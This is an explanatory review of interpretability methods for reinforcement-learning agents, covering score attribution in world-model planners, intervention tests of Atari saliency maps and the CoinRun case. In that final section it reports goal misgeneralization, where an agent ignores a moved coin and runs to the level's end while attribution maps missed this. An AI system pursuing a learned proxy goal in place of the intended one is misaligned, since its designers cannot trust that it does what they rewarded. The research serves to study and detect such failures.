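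To explain why the planner preferred plan A to plan B, the attribution has to go back to the current state or observation. The plans lead to different predicted states, so a feature of plan A's second state has no exact counterpart in plan B. Both plans start from the same input, however, and one can attribute the difference in their scores, S_A − S_B, to that input's features. Anything that shifts both scores equally then cancels, including the prediction errors shared by all candidate plans that *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) describes.

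This still doesn't show what the robot would do if the door were shut. The attribution keeps plan A's actions fixed, but a planner facing a shut door might find a third plan. Finding out requires running the whole search again with the door shut.

Two features of Dreamer agents complicate the calculation. Part of DreamerV3's latent state consists of discrete variables drawn at random. Gradients can pass through these draws only by approximation, and different draws give different rollouts, so the scores should be averaged over several rollouts. The latent state also includes a memory, so an attribution map over the current frame leaves out anything the agent remembers from earlier frames.

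The planner scores a latent state, and a rendered future frame is only a side output. Encoding that frame would produce a new latent state, which may differ from the one the planner scored, so a saliency map drawn on the frame may not explain the score.

### Planning with rollouts and training on them

Splitting a score into parts explains a choice only if the agent used that score to choose. MuZero uses its predictions to choose actions and, according to *World Models*, reached superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, also plans at decision time. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists TD-MPC2's family among agents that combine latent rollouts with learned values or model predictive control, in which an agent executes the start of a plan and then plans again.

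For agents like these, comparing the chosen plan with its best rival reproduces a comparison that affected the action. MuZero's search combines the results of many rollouts, so one would have to decompose the average of those results. The decomposition would also leave out the influence of MuZero's learned prior over actions.

Dreamer uses similar sums, but only to train the critic and the actor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training target, which in the notation used here is

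Gₖ = r̂ₖ + γ[(1 − λ)V(ẑₖ) + λGₖ₊₁]

At the last step, the bracket contains only the critic's value. The parameter λ sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic's estimates along the way. When λ is 1, the target is the score S from above. When λ is 0.95, the default in that text's sample code, plan A's delivery reward contributes 7.31 instead of 8.1, and the critic's values for the first two predicted states also contribute.

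Component heads could split this target too, since it is still a weighted sum. But the split would explain only one training update, and the trained actor results from a huge number of updates, many based on earlier versions of the reward head and the critic.

### Rewarded features that the frames don't show

The simplest way to connect rewards with frames is to mark the frames in which the model predicts a reward. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) did this for an Atari agent called IRIS. A yellow box marks each imagined frame in which the model predicts a positive reward, for example when the agent plugs a hole or kills an enemy. The viewer still has to work out what the reward is for, which is easy in these games but harder if several things happen at once.

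In DreamerV3, the decoder and the reward head share the same latent state but can use different parts of it. Hafner and colleagues describe how Dreamer 4's reward head works from extra tokens that receive a description of the task, which isn't in the image. These tokens can use the model's predictions about the world, but not the reverse. The same imagined frames can therefore have different predicted rewards under different tasks. The reward head also learns to predict rewards up to eight steps ahead from a single step, so its input likely contains information about the future that the current frame doesn't show.

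One could search for features the decoder doesn't draw by changing the latent state in the direction that lowers the predicted reward fastest, then rendering it again. If the predicted delivery reward fell from 10 to 4 while the frame stayed the same, the reward head would be relying on such a feature. The changed latent state would have to stay close to those the model normally produces.

Some world models have no decoder, including two Dreamer variants in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. NE-Dreamer learns by predicting the encoder's next output, and R2-Dreamer learns by matching its latent state to the encoder's current output. Decomposition still works on these models because it needs only rewards and values. Attribution to the real observation also works, but the predicted states cannot be shown as images.

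In the same work, the task reward can train a separate reward predictor without affecting the world model. The latent state might then lack a detail that matters for the reward, such as whether the parcel is fragile. The reward predictor would have to use something that usually accompanies fragility, such as the parcel's size. A correct attribution would identify size, because the prediction depends on it, even though the designer never rewarded it.

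### High scores from model errors

A planner selects the plan with the highest predicted score, so it tends to favour plans whose scores are overestimates. Suppose the world model leaves out a gate that is locked one time in five. Plan A's delivery is then worth 8 on average instead of 10, and its true score is 8.125, which is lower than plan B's. The explanation that the expected delivery outweighs the collision is still correct about why the planner chose plan A, but it is wrong about what will happen, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the split scores.

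Errors in the reward head enter the score directly. *DreamSmooth* (2023) notes that researchers had put far more effort into improving world models than into predicting rewards accurately. It cites a 2020 study of agents trained on stored data, in which accurate reward prediction correlated strongly with task performance, although only for tasks with frequent rewards.

More recently, Chen and colleagues studied errors in predicted states by training small networks, called probes, to identify which action caused a change in the latent state. They trained one probe on real changes and another on the world model's predicted changes, then tested each on both. In some models, the probe trained on predicted changes recovered the action easily from those changes but failed on real ones. The world model receives the action as an input, so its output can contain a trace of the action that is absent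 from real changes. If a planner's score depends on such a trace, an attribution through the rollout could pick out a feature that exists only in the model's predictions.

The direct way to find these errors is to execute the plans. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* keeps the planner's final candidates fixed and executes each one in a simulator. Different world models can then rank the same plans, whose outcomes are known. If each model ran its own search, a higher success rate could come from better candidates rather than more accurate ranking.

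### Planning by distance to a goal

Some planners have no reward to split. One example is LeWorldModel (LeWM), which consists of an encoder and a network that predicts the next latent state. A person supplies an image of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a latent state, z_g. The planner then looks for the actions that bring the last predicted state closest to it:

best plan = arg min d(ẑ_H, z_g)

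where d is a distance. A squared distance does divide into one term for each number in the latent state, but those numbers have no names. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, average the squared distance over all predicted steps, so their cost can also be split by time. This would show when a plan approaches the goal but not in what respect.

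The latent state may lack the objects that matter. Strohm and colleagues tested LeWM on new simulated tasks in which a small disc has to reach a coloured zone or push an object into one. LeWM succeeded in only 3 of 1,200 trials, compared with 98 percent of trials on an established task with one large block. A probe trained to read the disc's position from the latent state was barely more accurate than always guessing the average position. Very little of the image changed when the agent acted, so the encoder could leave out the disc and the objects and still predict well.

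As a result, almost every plan looked equally good. The costs of 1,000 random plans had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percent of their average. An attribution method would still return a map, but the map couldn't show how the planner took the objects into account, because the planner hardly did. After Strohm and colleagues added a training term that made the action recoverable from successive latent states, the probe could locate the disc accurately and the success rate rose to about 35 percent.

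With the repaired model, they replaced the goal image with a sentence naming a coloured zone. To find out whether the agent was following the colour in the sentence or heading for the place where the target zone usually was, they swapped the named zone with another. The agent finished closer to the named zone in all 300 test episodes and succeeded in 252, compared with 253 without the swap. This test, which required no attribution, is good evidence that the agent followed the colour.

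Even a correct explanation of a planner's score may not explain the agent's success. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed the action sequences that two goal-distance planners had considered. Using the scores, the planners selected better actions than they would have by chance, but they often rejected a successful sequence that the search had already found. In a maze task, planning succeeded in 91 percent of episodes, although the sequence with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random candidate. A wide search and frequent replanning from new observations helped compensate for the poor scores. An attribution of the score could show why the planner selected one sequence over another, but that selection may have contributed little to reaching the goal.

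### The Reverse World Model study

The reverse world model generates images of the state that should have come before the action the user expected. Singh and colleagues tested these images in an online experiment with 70 people, randomly assigning 37 to see the images and 33 to a control group.

Participants watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants couldn't use common sense to guess what had gone wrong. Both groups also saw four snapshots from each video, and the first group saw a generated image next to each snapshot. Participants then identified the failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

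| What the researchers changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took about the same time. The researchers had made each change themselves, so they knew the correct answers, unlike in many studies of explanations.

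But the study doesn't show that people learned what the agent valued. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that it would fail when something changed. The reverse model learned from the same experience, so its images tended to show that original environment. Participants could find the answer by comparing the snapshots with the images. A third group given ordinary pictures of the original environment would have shown how much the reverse model added.

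The scenario with the non-essential object bears most directly on what an agent relies on. The recipe didn't need the object, but the agent still failed without it. Only 10 of the 37 people shown generated images identified this cause, the lowest number in any scenario. Singh and colleagues suggest that users could use what they learn to change the environment and get the behaviour they want, but they didn't test this.

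### Attribution maps and interventions on latent planners

In 2026, several groups examined what planners with latent states depend on. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, built a model that plans a whole sequence of actions from one image and an instruction. It updates a latent state after each action and uses that state to choose the next one. To examine what the model depended on, they made maps that combine its attention to each part of the image with the gradient of the chosen action's score. The maps highlighted nearby walls in a maze and nearby holes on a frozen lake. When the task was to move a printer to a table, the highlighting shifted from the printer to the table after the pick-up.

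These maps explain a choice of action, not a reward or a value, because the model learned from examples of good actions. They also treat the latent state as fixed, but Xiao and colleagues create the first latent state from the image, so information about a wall can affect the action through that state without appearing on the map. Their robustness tests resized the mazes, inverted the colours and flipped the images. Each of these tests changed the whole image, so they don't show whether the highlighted wall or hole determined a particular action. Removing one hole and checking whether the next action changed would be a more direct test.

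*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (Zhu, Li and Zhu, 2026) compares attention maps from LeWM's encoder under different training settings. In the block-pushing task, a setting that strongly encouraged latent states to move in straight lines shifted attention from the block and the pusher to the centre of the image, and the success rate fell from about 95 to 55 percent. The shift in attention may have contributed to the failures, but the training setting could also have caused both separately. Each map's colours are scaled separately, so they show which parts of an image got the most attention but can't be used to compare the overall amount of attention between models.

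The researchers did intervene on another part of the model. The predicted change in the latent state has one part that depends linearly on the action and another that doesn't. In already trained models, they scaled up or down how much the second part differed between candidate actions. Removing these differences made the planner pick worse candidates and lowered average success in all nine settings they tested. In a robot-arm task, however, halving the differences made the planner's choices worse but raised the standard model's success. This fits Zhang and Li's finding that better scores and higher success don't always go together. The intervention is direct evidence about how the model's response to actions affects planning, but it doesn't test the attention maps. Testing those would require changing the highlighted parts of the image and seeing whether the planner ranks its candidates differently.

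Tracing a score to an early latent feature also assumes that the feature continues to affect later predictions. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tests whether edits to a latent state persist through a rollout. It compares eleven ways of editing DreamerV3's latent state in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. After eight predicted steps, the 95 percent confidence interval for the intended effect included zero for all eleven. The edits may have missed the relevant feature, or the model may have stopped using it after a few steps. In either case, finding a feature in the latent state isn't enough to show that changing it would change the predicted future.

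## Testing saliency maps by intervention

If a saliency map is brightest around the vase, the vase may have affected the robot's route, but the map alone doesn't prove it. To find out, someone has to change the vase and see whether the robot behaves differently.

### From a map to a testable claim

An observer who sees the map might say that the robot "is paying attention to the vase". No experiment could refute this, because it doesn't say what the robot would do if the vase were different. A testable version takes four steps:

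1. Name the highlighted object, here the vase.
2. Predict what the robot will do if the object changes. For example, if the vase stands in the middle of the short route, the robot should take the detour.
3. Make that change in the simulator and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run the robot many times and count how often it takes each route.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argued that researchers should change the game itself rather than the picture of it. Blurring or masking pixels produces images that the game could never show, and the network's output for them may mean little. Moving an object in the game produces an ordinary image. They also warned against changes that alter more than intended, such as moving the player, which changes its distance from everything else.

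They recommended stating the claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour.

### How researchers had used the maps

Atrey and colleagues first reviewed 90 papers that cited the work introducing four types of saliency map. Eleven of these papers used maps as evidence about an agent, making 46 claims in total. They treated the highlighted regions as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and also explained its behaviour in 40. They gave further experimental evidence for only three claims, or 7 percent.

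Two of those three experiments changed the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the maps suggested that the agent had memorised its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent kept to the route and did not collect the pellet.

The review describes the explanations as often unfalsifiable, but it doesn't count how many were. Its example is a claim that an agent in Seaquest "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. The figure of 3 in 46 therefore shows how rarely researchers tested their claims, not how many of the claims were false.

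### Three claims about Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own on agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic method. They used Toybox, a version of Atari games in which researchers can set the game state directly. For each altered state, they made three kinds of saliency map. Jacobian maps use gradients, perturbation maps blur small patches, and object maps mask whole objects.

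The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and people had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel should move the highlight with it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the highlight became weaker to the left and stronger to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

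In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The second claim was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the reward and the saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. All four changes reduced the reward, by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed close to normal. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

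| Change to the displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text calls the object-map correlations insignificant for all but one change, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four changes. Neither statement matters much, because the p-values correspond to about 1,000 data points, one per step, and neighbouring steps in a game aren't independent. The correlations are also weak, since even the largest would account for only about 8 percent of the variation.

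The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies in Amidar, because enemies seemed more salient when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance. In perturbation maps, all five enemies were more salient when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, although the paper reports that these maps showed no correlation. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed the relation, with a correlation of −0.13. This suggests that something else that varies during play, such as the stage of the game, produced the original pattern.

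### How far the results support the conclusion

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools, because they can suggest hypotheses but can't settle them. The Amidar example supports both points. The map correctly pointed to the score, which few people would have suspected the agent used, and changing the score did harm the agent's play. But the map gave almost no indication of how much harm each change would do.

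The other two tests are less direct because they measured only how the maps changed. The Breakout test did not record whether the agent still aimed at the moved tunnel. The map was misleading if the agent did, but if it aimed only at tunnels on one side, the map was right and the popular explanation was wrong. The enemy test also did not measure whether the agent dodged enemies that came close.

The paper's stronger statement, that the maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships", is right in the sense that a causal claim based on a map needs a separate test. The researchers tested three claims, which they chose because the behaviour looked unusual, interesting or popular, so the results can't show how often maps are wrong.

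### Scrambling the weights

Another test changes the network instead of the game. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test replaces the network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers. If the saliency map looks the same afterward, it can't be describing what the network learned.

The paper illustrates this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). With trained weights of 3 and 0.1, the gradient ranks the first input higher. With random weights of 0.2 and 2, it ranks the second higher, as it should. A method that only traced object outlines would give the same map both times, and the map could still look convincing because outlines often coincide with important objects.

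Researchers randomise the layers one after another, starting at the output, or randomise a single layer and keep the rest. They then measure how similar the new map is to the original. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld challenged that verdict in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), showing that the result depends on the images and the task. They put two objects into each image and trained one network to recognise the first object and another to recognise the second, so they knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check. A failed check is therefore a reason for suspicion, but the choice of task can also cause the failure.

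### Ranking maps for Atari agents

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the weight check to deep Q-networks (DQNs) that played four games. They compared SARFA and four other methods on 1,000 states per game. Occlusion Sensitivity covers patches with a single colour. Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). RISE covers many random parts of the image at once, and LIME hides whole segments and fits a simple model to the results.

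Randomising the network's weights changed most of the maps a great deal. The exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer, which most directly affects the choice of action, was randomised. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made no real difference to this, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all the actions together, largely fixed it. LIME also did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, but probably only because its maps always have edges in the same places.

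A map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues added an insertion test, similar to the pixel-adding measure used for VisionMask. The test starts with a fully covered image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the image, in the order given by the map. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output for its original action as pixels are uncovered.

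They measured two outputs. The Q-value of the chosen action mostly reflects how good the state is, while its advantage (the Q-value minus the value of the state) reflects how the action compares with the others. They also covered the image in two ways, with black and with random pixels. These are the results for Pac-Man, where a higher score is better:

| Method | Q-value, black | Q-value, random pixels | Advantage, black | Advantage, random pixels |
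|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| LIME (best-known segmentation, SLIC) | 2.47 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA scored best on the advantage with black pixels but worst with random pixels, where a random map beat it. Scores also varied widely from state to state. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method on the advantage with random pixels. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures.

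The researchers chose from 4,918 parameter settings using this same kind of test, yet no method did well throughout. Occlusion Sensitivity covers patches in black, which helps it when the test also uses black. When it used grey patches instead, its Q-value score for random pixels in Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its scores on tests with black fell to about the level of a random map. Such a map therefore shows which pixels matter when someone covers them in a particular way.

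Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for action preferences, and Occlusion Sensitivity or RISE for the value of the state. This is plausible, since SARFA ignores anything that shifts every Q-value equally and Occlusion Sensitivity does not. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods regularly did. Someone who uses a value map to find out why an agent turned left may be shown the score because it predicts future reward.

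### The case for saliency

Recent defenders of saliency accept much of this criticism and have changed how they use the maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and average it over 50 frames. This gives each object a share of the saliency, which they can compare between agents and follow through training. Since they use the same frames every time, any change in the shares must come from the weights, which answers the objection that maps merely trace outlines.

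In Breakout, bricks received about 60 percent of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN, and about 20 percent in agents trained with A2C or PPO, another actor-critic method. The researchers then recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward

A value of −1 means the agent scored nothing. The DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, while the A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. Changing the score display and the wall, which the maps did not highlight, had no measurable effect on any agent.

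This is better evidence than a few edited frames because the study covered ten agents per algorithm, the maps distinguished the agents that would fail from those that would not, and a control change of similar size had no effect. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks. But recolouring tests only whether an agent depends on colour, so the A2C and PPO agents might still depend on where the bricks are.

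A second experiment used versions of Pong with two balls. In one version the second ball earned no reward but still had some saliency. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the colours didn't change this. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball sometimes went for it, which neither the reward function nor the game score would have revealed.

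The third experiment is weaker. A simulated arm had to press buttons, and the maps suggested that it relied more on the sensed position of its joints than on seeing the buttons. For new agents trained with moving buttons, the maps showed more saliency on the buttons. This fits the explanation, but moving the buttons for the original agents would have tested it directly.

Beylier and colleagues note that someone has to define the objects in advance, and that object shares can hide relations such as distance and speed. The claim about nearby enemies in Amidar was about one such relation, distance.

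Another response is to use action-specific maps, such as those Zuo and colleagues made with VisionMask. These maps led to simple predictions that held in the scenes the paper showed. When the researchers removed a shark that the map highlighted in Seaquest, the agent stopped firing, and when they removed the car in front in a racing game, the agent accelerated.

### Recent faithfulness benchmarks

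For larger comparisons, researchers rely on automatic scores. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual score, which measures how much the agent's performance drops when the features an explanation marks as critical are removed. Like reward matching, this score can miss features that affect a choice but not its result. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of agents, instead masks important or unimportant features and compares the model's outputs before and after.

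Different scores can rank the same maps differently. In Zuo and colleagues' Seaquest results, SARFA came second of six methods when the test removed the most salient pixels first, and fifth when it added them first. They also measured how stable each map was when the image changed slightly. RISE did best, but its maps were almost uniform, and a map that highlights everything equally is always stable.

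*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds the same problem in explanations of AI models generally. One criterion is whether the scores predict small changes in the output, another is whether the marked features are enough to preserve the output, and a third is whether removing them changes it. A different explanation can score best on each criterion. For example, either the door or the exit sign is enough for a high value, so an explanation that names only the door passes the second test and fails the third.

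A benchmark with known answers would help, but there seems to be none yet that scores saliency maps against the known inner workings of a trained agent. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. Their versions match the reference emulator exactly in memory and on screen for all 64 games they tested, so researchers can check an attribution, such as which input moved an object on the screen, against the known program. However, that program covers only the console and its games, and the network that plays them remains opaque. Maier and colleagues present the rebuilt console as a foundation and have not yet ranked any methods on it.

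### What a passed test leaves open

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Most Atari agents never saw blacked-out or blurred frames in training, so masking tests fail the second condition. Moving an object within the game comes closer to meeting it if the new arrangement could occur in normal play.

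Even then, a passed test shows only that a feature affects an output in the states tested. If the robot turns left when someone moves the blue carpet left, it may be heading for the carpet or using it to find the door. To find out which, researchers would have to test the robot in a room where the carpet and the door are in different directions.

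## The CoinRun agent: what value attribution showed and what the agent pursued

Researchers have run this kind of test on an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. In 2020, one team used attribution to find which objects raised or lowered the agent's value estimate, and the coin was among those that raised it. In 2021, another team moved the coin from its usual place, and the same agent ran past it.

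### The agent and its reward

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and must get past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates a new layout for every level but always puts the coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced a little for the time this takes.

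The 2020 team trained its agent with PPO for about two billion steps. The agent has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, with two small squares in the corner that show its speed. Five convolutional layers detect patterns at each position in the image, and further layers turn these into ten outputs, one for the value and nine for the actions. The actor and the critic therefore share everything except the last layer. The agent failed only about one level in 200.

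### Finding object detectors

The team used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, but attributed the value to the activations of the third convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer has 32 channels at every position, far too many to inspect one by one, so the team grouped them:

1. They computed the scores for a few thousand frames.
2. They separated the positive scores from the negative ones, because the grouping method accepts only non-negative numbers.
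3. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to find a few combinations of channels that account for most of the scores.
4. They looked at the image patches that activated each combination most strongly and named it after what they saw, such as "coin" or "buzzsaw obstacle".

Coins usually had positive scores, while buzzsaws and enemies usually had negative ones. The detectors also explained two sudden errors in the value estimate. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall activated the coin detector, and the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent. In another, the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw detector, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent. Each error lasted one step and didn't change what the agent did.

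### Editing the weights

The team then tested two of the detectors by editing the network. Let a be the third layer's activations at one position and v the direction that corresponds to buzzsaws. The edit changes the next layer's weights so that it in effect receives

a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v

in place of a. This removes the buzzsaw signal and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The team ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted how often each obstacle caused a failure:

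| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw signal removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy signal removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is strong evidence, because each edit mainly increased the failures it targeted. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose, which can be explained by enemies turning around. But removing the buzzsaw signal caused only about 39 percent as many extra failures as making buzzsaws invisible. Further edits never raised this figure much above 50 percent without harming the agent's other abilities, so the network must have another way of detecting buzzsaws.

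The edits affected the actor as well as the critic, because both depend on the same layer. The team did not report a similar edit for the coin.

### Fewer training levels, fewer clear features

The team suspected that clear object detectors appear only if training is varied enough. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. These are the averages:

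| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

When the agent was trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. It had apparently memorised how long each level took.

The judgements were subjective, and for the agents trained on 100 levels they ranged from 4 to 53 percent. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the value curve, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The team called its hypothesis "highly unproven" and warned that some scores had the wrong sign, with buzzsaws occasionally appearing to raise the value.

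Even 100,000 levels varied only the layout. The coin was at the end of every one.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers also tested the agent that the 2020 team had released, and it did the same.

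They describe "get to the end of the level" as the agent's behavioural objective, meaning the goal that best predicts what it does. This description doesn't require the network to store a goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a similar definition but add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, because otherwise it could miss the coin through lack of skill.

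Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as this percentage rose, and 2 percent was enough to cut these failures to roughly a third. However, the agents died or got stuck more often.

The number of coins an agent collects doesn't show whether it was aiming for them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 changed levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in view behind the agent, but it kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

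### Attribution in the changed levels

Koch's group then applied the 2020 team's attribution tools to the changed levels. The coin generally no longer had a positive score. The original analysis had found one feature for coins, but when Koch's team grouped the channels again, several features included coins, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They considered this result inconclusive.

They also followed the value estimate through a single run. It rose sharply when the wall at the far right came into view and responded much less, if at all, to the coin. This suggests that the critic had also learned to associate the end of the level with reward, although one run can't show how consistent this was.

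A later version of the paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adds plain gradient maps of the value. The end wall had large scores in both ordinary and changed levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws had large scores only occasionally. The researchers looked only at the size of the scores because their signs were hard to interpret. They concluded that the wall seemed more important to the value than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

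A careful reader could have formed the right hypothesis from these maps using ordinary levels alone, but could not have confirmed it. The wall would also get a large score if the critic used it to predict where the coin will be.

### Where actor and critic may differ

The researchers also tested the critic and the actor separately. In a test with 950 samples, the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. In another, they made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials.

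If the agent had been heading for the wall, it would have had no reason to continue past it, so "move right" describes the actor better than "reach the end of the level", even though the critic's estimate rose at the wall. The two goals produce the same behaviour in every level with a solid wall. Proving that the actor's behaviour conflicted with the critic's estimates would also require showing that the critic's estimate was lower beyond the wall than in front of it.

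Such a difference is possible even in a shared network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how the actor's and the critic's training objectives can pull the shared layers in different directions. If the critic's objective dominates, the layers may become good for predicting value but poor for choosing actions.

Garcin and colleagues also measured how much information a network holds for telling successive moments from unrelated ones. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's held 96 percent less of this information than a shared network, and the critic's held 324 percent more. The critic needs to follow how a situation develops, while an actor that always moves right hardly needs to. They also found a separate critic affects which experience the agent collects during training. A critic that responds to the wrong feature can therefore influence what the actor learns,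 even if the actor doesn't use the critic after training.

### The reply from the 2020 team

A member of the 2020 team agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he gave several reasons to be cautious about the lost coin attribution.

The released agent learned on the original version of CoinRun, but the changed levels used the version from the Procgen benchmark, which lacks the two squares that show the agent's speed. The images therefore differed in more than the coin's position.

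Koch's group also used the changed levels to choose which combinations of channels to display, so a coin detector with a weaker but still positive score might have dropped off the list. One could check this by choosing the combinations on ordinary levels and computing their scores on the changed ones.

Even if the score really fell, the fall could have two causes. A feature's score is roughly its activation multiplied by how strongly the value responds to it. If the coin detector has an activation of 10 in ordinary levels and each unit adds 0.003 to the value, its score is 0.03. The score would fall to 0.003 if the activation dropped to 1 because the detector no longer recognised the coin. It would also fall to 0.003 if the activation stayed at 10 but each unit added only 0.0003, because the later layers no longer linked the coin to a higher value.

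Another objection in the reply concerned the mixed features. Their names came from the image patches that activated them most strongly, and coins can appear in most of those patches even if a feature responds only weakly to coins.

Nobody seems to have published results from these checks, so the loss of coin attribution in the changed levels is weak evidence about how the critic works. The behavioural result is much better supported, because it appeared in both newly trained agents and the released one. The missing checks also don't affect the weight-edit results, because those edits concerned obstacles, which the agent continued to avoid.

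### Why ordinary levels could not settle the question

Imagine two critics that are identical except for their coin detector. One detector responds to any coin, and the other only to a coin beside the end wall. An active detector adds 0.03 to the value:

| What the frame shows | Any-coin detector | Coin-beside-wall detector |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | 0 | 0 |
| Coin beside the end wall | +0.03 | +0.03 |
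| Coin in the middle of the level | +0.03 | 0 |

Only the first two rows occur in ordinary levels. In those rows, the two networks have the same activations and the same later layers, so any method that attributes the value to this layer must give them the same scores. The scores can therefore be right without showing which detector the agent has. A person who looked at the patches would label both detectors "coin". In the 2020 false detection, the yellow-brown shape was next to a wall, so even that example doesn't rule out the second detector.

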